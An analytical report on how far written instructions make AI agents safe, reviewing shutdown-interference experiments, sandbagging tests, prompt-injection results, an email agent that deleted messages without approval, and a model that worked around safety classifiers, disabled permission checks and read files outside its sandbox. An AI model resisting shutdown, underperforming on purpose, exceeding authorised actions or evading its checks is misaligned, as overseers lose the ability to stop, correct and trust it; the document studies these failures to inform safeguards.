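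The best evidence for self-preservation comes from a variant in which Palisade warned the model that the machine held its only copy, and that it would never run again if the machine shut down. Every model that received this warning interfered with shutdown more. However, the scenario is far-fetched, and a model might respond by acting out a familiar story about a rogue AI. The instruction's wording may have a similar effect, since people say things like "allow yourself to be shut down" to machines mainly in fiction. When Palisade changed "yourself" to "the machine", o3 interfered less, but the other models did not.

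Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* reports the opposite result with clearer instructions, even when the prompt gave the model more reason to resist. The prompt stated that shutdown took priority and warned the model that shutdown would wipe it and a newer model would then replace it. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500. All three also complied every time when the shutdown request came after they had submitted their answers. A model with a drive for self-preservation should have resisted then too, because shutdown is just as final after the math problems are finished.

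That last result fits the idea that models interfere with shutdown in order to finish their tasks, since a model that stops halfway earns no reward in reinforcement learning. Palisade favors this explanation. Its spokesperson, Petr Lebedev, compared the models to a robot that looks both ways before crossing the road to fetch coffee. The robot avoids traffic so that it can bring back the coffee, and it doesn't need to want to survive to do that.

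But unclear instructions would produce the same result, since a model that has already finished its task faces no conflict. Prompts that state the priority explicitly are a better test of the two explanations. If models interfered only because they didn't know which instruction took priority, "even if you have not completed the task" should have stopped the interference. It lowered Grok 4's interference by only 5 points, and in Palisade's 2025 tests codex-mini still interfered in 47% of runs with that wording. Uncertainty about priority therefore probably doesn't fully explain the behavior of these two models.

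Unclear instructions may explain most of Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown. Google DeepMind used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that triggered the shutdown. Gemini did so 7% of the time without an instruction to comply, 84% with one given in advance and 100% with a clarified version. Many of the failures were harmless, such as looking at a file first or trying to submit the answers early. The clarified prompt also told Gemini to keep requesting tasks, because in some runs it had thought that accepting shutdown meant doing nothing. Some of the improvement therefore came from explaining how to comply.

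Gemini may also not have taken the shutdown message at face value. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without an instruction, its reasoning raised the question of whether the message was part of the real challenge. With the advance instruction, there were fewer non-compliant runs, but the share with this question rose to 89%. A model that treats the shutdown as a puzzle set by the user may interfere in an attempt to do what the user wants.

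The difference in wording mattered, because Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well than Google DeepMind's even in Google DeepMind's own version of the test. A small replication, done as a one-week project and published by BlueDot, supports this. A participant ran Palisade's code on o4-mini with the instruction in the system prompt, and the model interfered in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's results. With wording modeled on Google DeepMind's, it interfered in none of 100 runs. Neither Google DeepMind nor the BlueDot participant tested that wording on Grok 4, the model that had most resisted Palisade's clearer prompts.

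Gerson and Aditya found that unclear instructions could explain another apparent case of self-preservation. They gave models an arithmetic test along with a document warning that any model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have abilities removed. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, and o3 did so in 31.6%. R1's reasoning suggested that it had interpreted the user as wanting a low score. After edits to remove that impression, the rates fell to 4.2% and 0%. But the edits also made the document longer and marked the warning as irrelevant to models or moved it to the end, so the models may have given it less weight.

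One commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected to this line of argument, saying that a model that sees shutdown as an obstacle to its task, and acts on that, is doing what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. The commenter argued that an explicit instruction can override this reasoning for now, but nobody can list every harmful action that might help a model reach its goal. Someone replied that protecting the current task is different from having a general drive to survive that training has instilled, and that the experiment gives no evidence of such a drive. Both accepted that current models give explicit instructions a lot of weight. The first commenter expected the reasoning to influence models more as developers train them on longer tasks. Tests on 2025 models can't settle whether it will.

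Thorstad is more skeptical about what the test can show, because the task involved no serious harm, a single study of one task is a weak basis for general claims, and most of the interference that continued despite an instruction to allow shutdown came from Grok 4. The last point holds when the instruction is in the user's message, but it understates the problem when the instruction is in the system prompt, where other models also became less obedient.

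### Requests to stop newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of Palisade's test on models released in 2026. The closest recent experiment, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), addresses a different question. The researchers took records of coding agents at work, cut each one off partway, inserted a request to stop, and noted whether the model agreed, postponed, refused or carried on with the task. The records came from two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers' sessions. The six requests ranged from a simple "Stop now, please" to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its token budget.

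The prompt identified a trusted operator and let the model verify by digital signature that the request was genuine. With this protocol, the seven models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks with the same requests in plain text, without a trusted operator or a signature. Finally, they hid a request in files and query results that the agent read, and the correct response was to ignore it. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

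| Model | Non-compliance with the protocol | Non-compliance without it | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

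Fable ignored 23% of genuine requests when it couldn't check who had sent them and none when it could. Gemini was easier to stop without the protocol, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden requests, so anyone able to put text into a file, not just its operator, could have interrupted its work. The hidden requests all used the wording that models had obeyed most readily in the tests without the protocol, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

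Besides providing the signature check, the protocol named a trusted operator and added a reminder to each request, so the check alone may not account for the improvement. Models often decided without using the check. In the developers' sessions, however, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

The reasons models gave offer some support for the idea that non-compliance comes from a tendency to finish the task. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (38.6% of non-compliant responses, mostly from Qwen), followed by putting the task first (22.0%). Kimi confirmed one shutdown request, then postponed shutting down because it had not yet submitted a completed fix. When the token budget was nearly gone, it treated the order to stop as a reason to hurry. However, on SWE-bench about half of the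 non-compliant responses gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real cause.

None of this suggests that stronger models ignore requests to stop more often. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings with the protocol, while the 27-billion-parameter Qwen had the highest average rate. But the seven models come from seven developers, so differences in training could account for the pattern. The newer Grok's low rate also doesn't show that xAI has fixed the behaviour Palisade found, because the models in this test had no shutdown mechanism to interfere with. The test also began only once the request had arrived, so, as Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that persuaded its operator never to ask would count as fully compliant.

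## Relying on written instructions as a safeguard

The experiments on cheating and shutdown mostly measure how often a model breaks a rule in a single task. A company that deploys an agent may run it thousands of times, often with nobody watching, and has to decide whether a rule the model usually follows is good enough. That depends on how the failures are distributed and how much harm one would do.

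### Small failure rates over many tasks

When told to solve cybersecurity puzzles legitimately, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still attempted to cheat on 4.3% of them. Suppose an agent breaks a company's rule at that rate, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance of at least one failure in n tasks is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the failure rate. For 50 tasks, P is 1 − 0.957⁵⁰, or about 89%. If a better model or prompt cuts the failure rate to a tenth, P falls to 19%, but a company that then gives the agent ten times as much work is back at 88%. To keep P below 5% over 50 tasks, the rule could fail in only about one task in a thousand.

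Estimates of p are often rough. Sonnet's 4.3%, for example, comes from one task out of 23, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 22%. Over 50 tasks, a rate of 0.1% gives about a 5% chance of at least one failure, while a rate of 22% makes at least one almost certain.

Newer models can be much more reliable and still fail too often. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates on a test of destructive actions: 25.0% for Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. If failures were independent, a 0.8% rate would still mean a 33% chance of at least one failure in 50 such tasks, although ordinary work probably presents fewer chances to do damage than the test did.

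Failures are rarely independent. A model that misunderstands a rule in one task may misunderstand it in every similar task. The table shows three ways to get an average of 2.15 failures per company over 50 tasks.

| How failures are distributed | Companies with at least one failure | Average failures in those companies |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% of tasks in every company, independently | 89% | 2.4 |
| 43% of tasks in a tenth of companies, none in the rest | 10% | 21.5 |
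| Every task in 4.3% of companies, none in the rest | 4.3% | 50 |

Clustering makes a failure less likely for any one company but much worse for the companies it affects. It also makes failures harder to find in advance, because a company whose tests leave out the kind of task where they occur will see no failures.

Real failures do cluster. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes a test of 110 browser scenarios. Each contained a prompt injection, which is text planted to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, without its extra safeguards, in 23 of 1,100 attempts (2.09%). If those successes had been independent, about 21 scenarios would have had at least one. Instead, all 23 came from seven scenarios, in which the attack worked about a third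 of the time.

A large average improvement may also not be enough when a single breach is expensive. Suppose an agent saves a firm $20 per task and a breach costs $100,000. Even at a failure rate of 0.43%, the expected loss is $430 per task, and the firm avoids a net loss only if the rule fails no more than once in 5,000 tasks. If a breach only meant spending $50 to correct an email, a failure rate of 4.3% would cost about $2 per task, and the agent would be well worth using.

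### What developers said in 2026

Companies that sell models also publish advice on how to prompt their own models, usually without the data behind it.

Much of the advice on prompting is to write less. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The old prompt told Claude to write no code comments by default and to limit any comment to one short line, while the new one tells it to match the surrounding code. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instruction files written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that describe the desired outcome. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI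 says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, OpenAI wants developers to start again from the smallest prompt that works.

Some of the developers' advice assumes that newer models pay more attention to prompts, and the developers do not say that they pay less. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as more responsive to the system prompt than earlier models. A forceful instruction that once made a model use a tool often enough may now make the model overuse it, so Anthropic suggests replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when" with "Use this tool when". OpenAI says GPT-5.5 interprets prompts literally and thoroughly, a trait that seems to have hurt GPT-5 in Khan's arithmetic test.

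The text Anthropic deleted in its 80% cut no longer improved coding scores, but those scores do not measure whether the models became more likely to do something the old prompt had forbidden. Anthropic still advises developers to state what the model should and should not do, noting that Fable 5 occasionally takes actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email. In Anthropic's tests, an instruction to check every progress claim against a tool result nearly eliminated fabricated status reports, though the company gives no rates. The advice to shorten prompts therefore applies mainly to instructions about procedure and style.

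Some instructions fail even on the newest models. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly did not stop it from thinking when the effort setting was medium or higher, and recommends lowering that setting instead.

The system card has more detailed figures. Anthropic sent its models harmful requests in seven languages, first without a system prompt and then with the one used on claude.ai, its consumer service. It also sent harmless requests on sensitive subjects to see how many the models refused. All of these tests ran without the monitoring that Anthropic adds in production.

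| Model | Unsafe answers without the prompt | Unsafe answers with it | Share removed | Harmless requests refused without it | Harmless requests refused with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 91% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 60% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 76% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 85% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Fable 5.1 gave unsafe answers most often without the claude.ai prompt and almost least often with it. Anthropic graded strictly, counting as unsafe some answers that discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. The prompt contains more than safety instructions, so these figures measure the effect of the whole prompt. Usama and Chang found that safety prompts barely changed models' activations on ordinary questions but greatly changed their behaviour on harmful requests.

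Long conversations were harder. When a simulated user talked about suicide or self-harm over many turns, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout in 60% (±14 points) of conversations without the prompt and 94% (±7 points) with it. A company that relied on the prompt alone could still expect some serious failures.

### The rule an email agent apparently lost

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her real email account. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that she asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting messages anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

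The model may have lost the rule from its context, misread it, or read it correctly and overridden it. Losing it is the most likely explanation. The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, and the main known difference was that the real inbox was much bigger. When a conversation gets too long for the model's context, agent software often replaces earlier text with a summary, which can leave out a rule. SmarterArticles reports that this appears to have happened. A log of what the model received before its first deletion would confirm or rule this out. Misreading is unlikely because the instruction was clear.

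The agent's own explanation is weak evidence that it overrode the rule. When Yue asked whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". But her question restated the rule, so the agent could have given that answer even if the rule had been missing when it deleted the messages.

Its failure to stop is a separate problem. The software may not have delivered her message while the agent was busy, or the model may have read the message and carried on.

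If the rule had dropped out, the agent was in the Y(without) condition, and the incident shows a kind of failure that short tests miss, not that capable models disobey. People give more capable models longer jobs, so the risk of losing an instruction could grow even as models become better at following instructions that remain in their context. Developers can reduce this risk by reinserting important rules whenever the software shortens the history. Read-only access to the mailbox would have prevented the deletions under all three explanations.

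Agents also exceed their authority in less dramatic ways. In an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, agents acted outside what their users had authorized in 19.2% of test runs, SmarterArticles reports. In some violations, the agent probably recognizes the rule and overrides it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model recognized them as transgressions at the time. Stating the rule more clearly may do little in such cases.

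### Authorized and unauthorized steerability

Following instructions more closely is a benefit only when the instructions are good. Hoscilowicz defines authorized steerability as the ability of a model's builders and users to get the behaviour they intend, and unauthorized steerability as the ability of attackers to get behaviour the model is supposed to refuse. Safety requires high authorized steerability, while security requires low unauthorized steerability.

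The same responsiveness to instructions that lets a developer make a model safer can also let an attacker make it less safe. In the Qwen3 experiments, short suffixes could either suppress or encourage resistance to shutdown.

Recent system cards contain some evidence of the same trade-off. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 by most measures of alignment but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models, but Anthropic found that it was more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorization that it couldn't verify. It was also more willing than other recent Claude models to follow system prompt instructions to state falsehoods if it judged the harm to be low.

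These comparisons don't prove that better obedience caused the regressions, since the models differ in much of their training. Sonnet 5, for instance, also became better at resisting misuse.

The two kinds of steerability can differ when a model can tell who wrote an instruction. A prompt injection usually arrives in a web page or file, so developers can train models to treat it as information rather than as an order. In a stress test of coding agents, a strong automated attacker succeeded in none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic's safety system sent about 64% of requests to an older model instead, and all of the attacker's successes came through that model. The requests that Fable answered may have been easier to handle, so the result could overstate its resistance.

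A harmful system prompt is harder to distinguish from a legitimate one because both arrive in the same place. The model has to judge the request by its content or use outside evidence of identity, such as the digital signatures in the tests of requests to stop. Trained values can also limit what any system prompt can achieve, as they may have done when Claude Sonnet 4 resisted arguing for government restrictions on rights. If those limits are too strict, they also block legitimate uses.

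For open-weight models, which anyone can download, instructions offer little protection against deliberate misuse. A malicious user can delete the system prompt, replace it or retrain the model to stop refusing. Hoscilowicz argues that the only widely used way to keep authorized steerability high while reducing unauthorized steerability is to keep the weights private and provide access through an interface that the developer can monitor. Proposed alternatives include removing dangerous knowledge from the weights, or releasing weights that stop working well when someone retrains them, which Hoscilowicz regards as a deterrent at best.

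### Instructions, training and permissions

Deployers can rarely choose how a model is trained, but the effects of training still matter when they decide how much to rely on the prompt. The table compares trained behaviour with instructions and permission limits, such as withholding a tool or requiring a person's approval.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Typical failure | Who can change it, and how fast |
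|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The text staying in context, and the model understanding it and giving it priority | The software drops the text, or the model misreads or overrides it | The deployer, in minutes |
| Trained behaviour | Training that carries over to the situation at hand | Training rewarded the wrong thing, or the situation is unfamiliar | The developer, often only in a later model |
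| Limit on permissions | Correct software and no other route to the forbidden result | A bug, or a route that the deployer overlooked | The deployer, with some engineering |

Instructions are easy to write and take effect immediately. A shop that finds its assistant promising refunds can add a sentence forbidding it that same afternoon. A manager or auditor can also read that sentence, which nobody can do directly with a rule stored in a model's weights.

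Written rules can also make distinctions that software cannot easily check. Anthropic recommends a block of instructions for agents that handle payments and records, and one instruction forbids writing a message in someone's name that hides their absence from the people who rely on them. A program could block every message, but it would have trouble identifying the ones that mislead in this way.

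The main argument against relying on an instruction for safety is that the model has to apply it to itself. Anthropic states in the same guidance that the block "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything", and tells developers to have a person approve every use of a tool that can move money. If an agent should never make payments, Anthropic recommends giving it a tool that can queue payments for a person to release, but no tool that can send them. If the model then forgets or overrides its instructions, the result is an unwanted payment request in the queue.

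Mistakes in training can be hard to see from outside. While Mythos 5.1 was in training, some computer-use exercises accidentally rewarded it for guessing login credentials, and it began guessing them in other exercises too. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from future training runs. A deployer who found such a habit in a finished model could only add an instruction against it or restrict the model's access.

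Permissions can also fail. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, and occasionally starting other agents with their permission checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. An outside tester also saw the model use a software flaw to read files outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. More capable models are likely to find more of these flaws. Still, once engineers find a flaw, they can fix it with more certainty than they can fix how a model interprets a sentence.

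Automatic checks outside the model can also catch what the model misses. In the browser test, 23 attacks on Opus 5 succeeded without additional safeguards, and none did when Anthropic switched on a system that looks for prompt injections and reviews the agent's actions before they run.

Adding a permission check to a written instruction can greatly reduce the risk of harm. If the instruction fails in 4.3% of tasks and the check misses 1% of those breaches, 0.043% of tasks end in harm. If tasks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful outcome in 50 tasks falls from 89% to about 2%. But the 1% has to come from tests in which the model is already breaking the rule, because a model that tries to get around an instruction may also try to get around the check.

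### Retesting a rule on a new model

A company needs to retest a rule that worked on one model before relying on it with the next. OpenAI's *Prompting* advises developers to keep a history of their prompts and test every change. Changing the model can alter a prompt's effect as much as changing its text. Anthropic's best-practices guide gives several wordings of an instruction about children's medicine doses and tells developers to use the one for their model exactly as written.

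A useful test compares the old and new models with the instruction, without it and with a reworded version:

1. Collect tasks from real use, and add some in which breaking the rule is the easiest way to finish. Include jobs as long as the longest real ones, because short tasks will not reveal a rule that drops out of context.
2. Run both models on every task under all three prompts, with the same tools and settings, in a sandbox where a breach does no harm.
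3. Record breaches, completed tasks and legitimate actions that the model refused to take. Otherwise a model that does nothing would look perfectly safe.
4. Check the logs to see whether the rule was still in context at each breach.

The reworded version should keep the rule's meaning but state its purpose or priority more clearly, which can matter a lot. In one evaluation, Opus 4.5 got around a written policy by finding an indirect way to make a forbidden modification for a customer. Anthropic found that it stopped when the policy explicitly ruled out every path to a modification, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*.

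The table gives invented breach rates for a new model and a likely interpretation of each pattern.

| With the rule | Without it | Reworded | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 1% | The rule works, and the exact wording matters little |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | The model already behaves this way on these tasks |
| 20% | 30% | 2% | The old wording was the problem |
| 20% | 22% | 21% | Neither wording has much influence, so the deployer should limit permissions |
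| 20% | 5% | 4% | The old wording makes the behaviour worse |

In the second case, the rule may still be worth keeping if breaking it would do serious harm, since the tests could have missed the situation in which it matters. The last case is rare. One example is Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated slightly more often when told to do its own work.

The number of runs limits what a company can conclude. If n independent runs produce no breaches, the company can be 95% confident that the true breach rate is below about 3/n. Sixty runs without a breach therefore rule out rates above about 5%, while ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000. Telling a breach rate of 20% from one of 10% takes about 200 runs per prompt. Because failures cluster, spreading these runs over many kinds of task is better than repeating a few. A small company may not be able to afford 3,000 runs. Withholding a dangerous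 tool will then often be cheaper than establishing that the model can be trusted with it.
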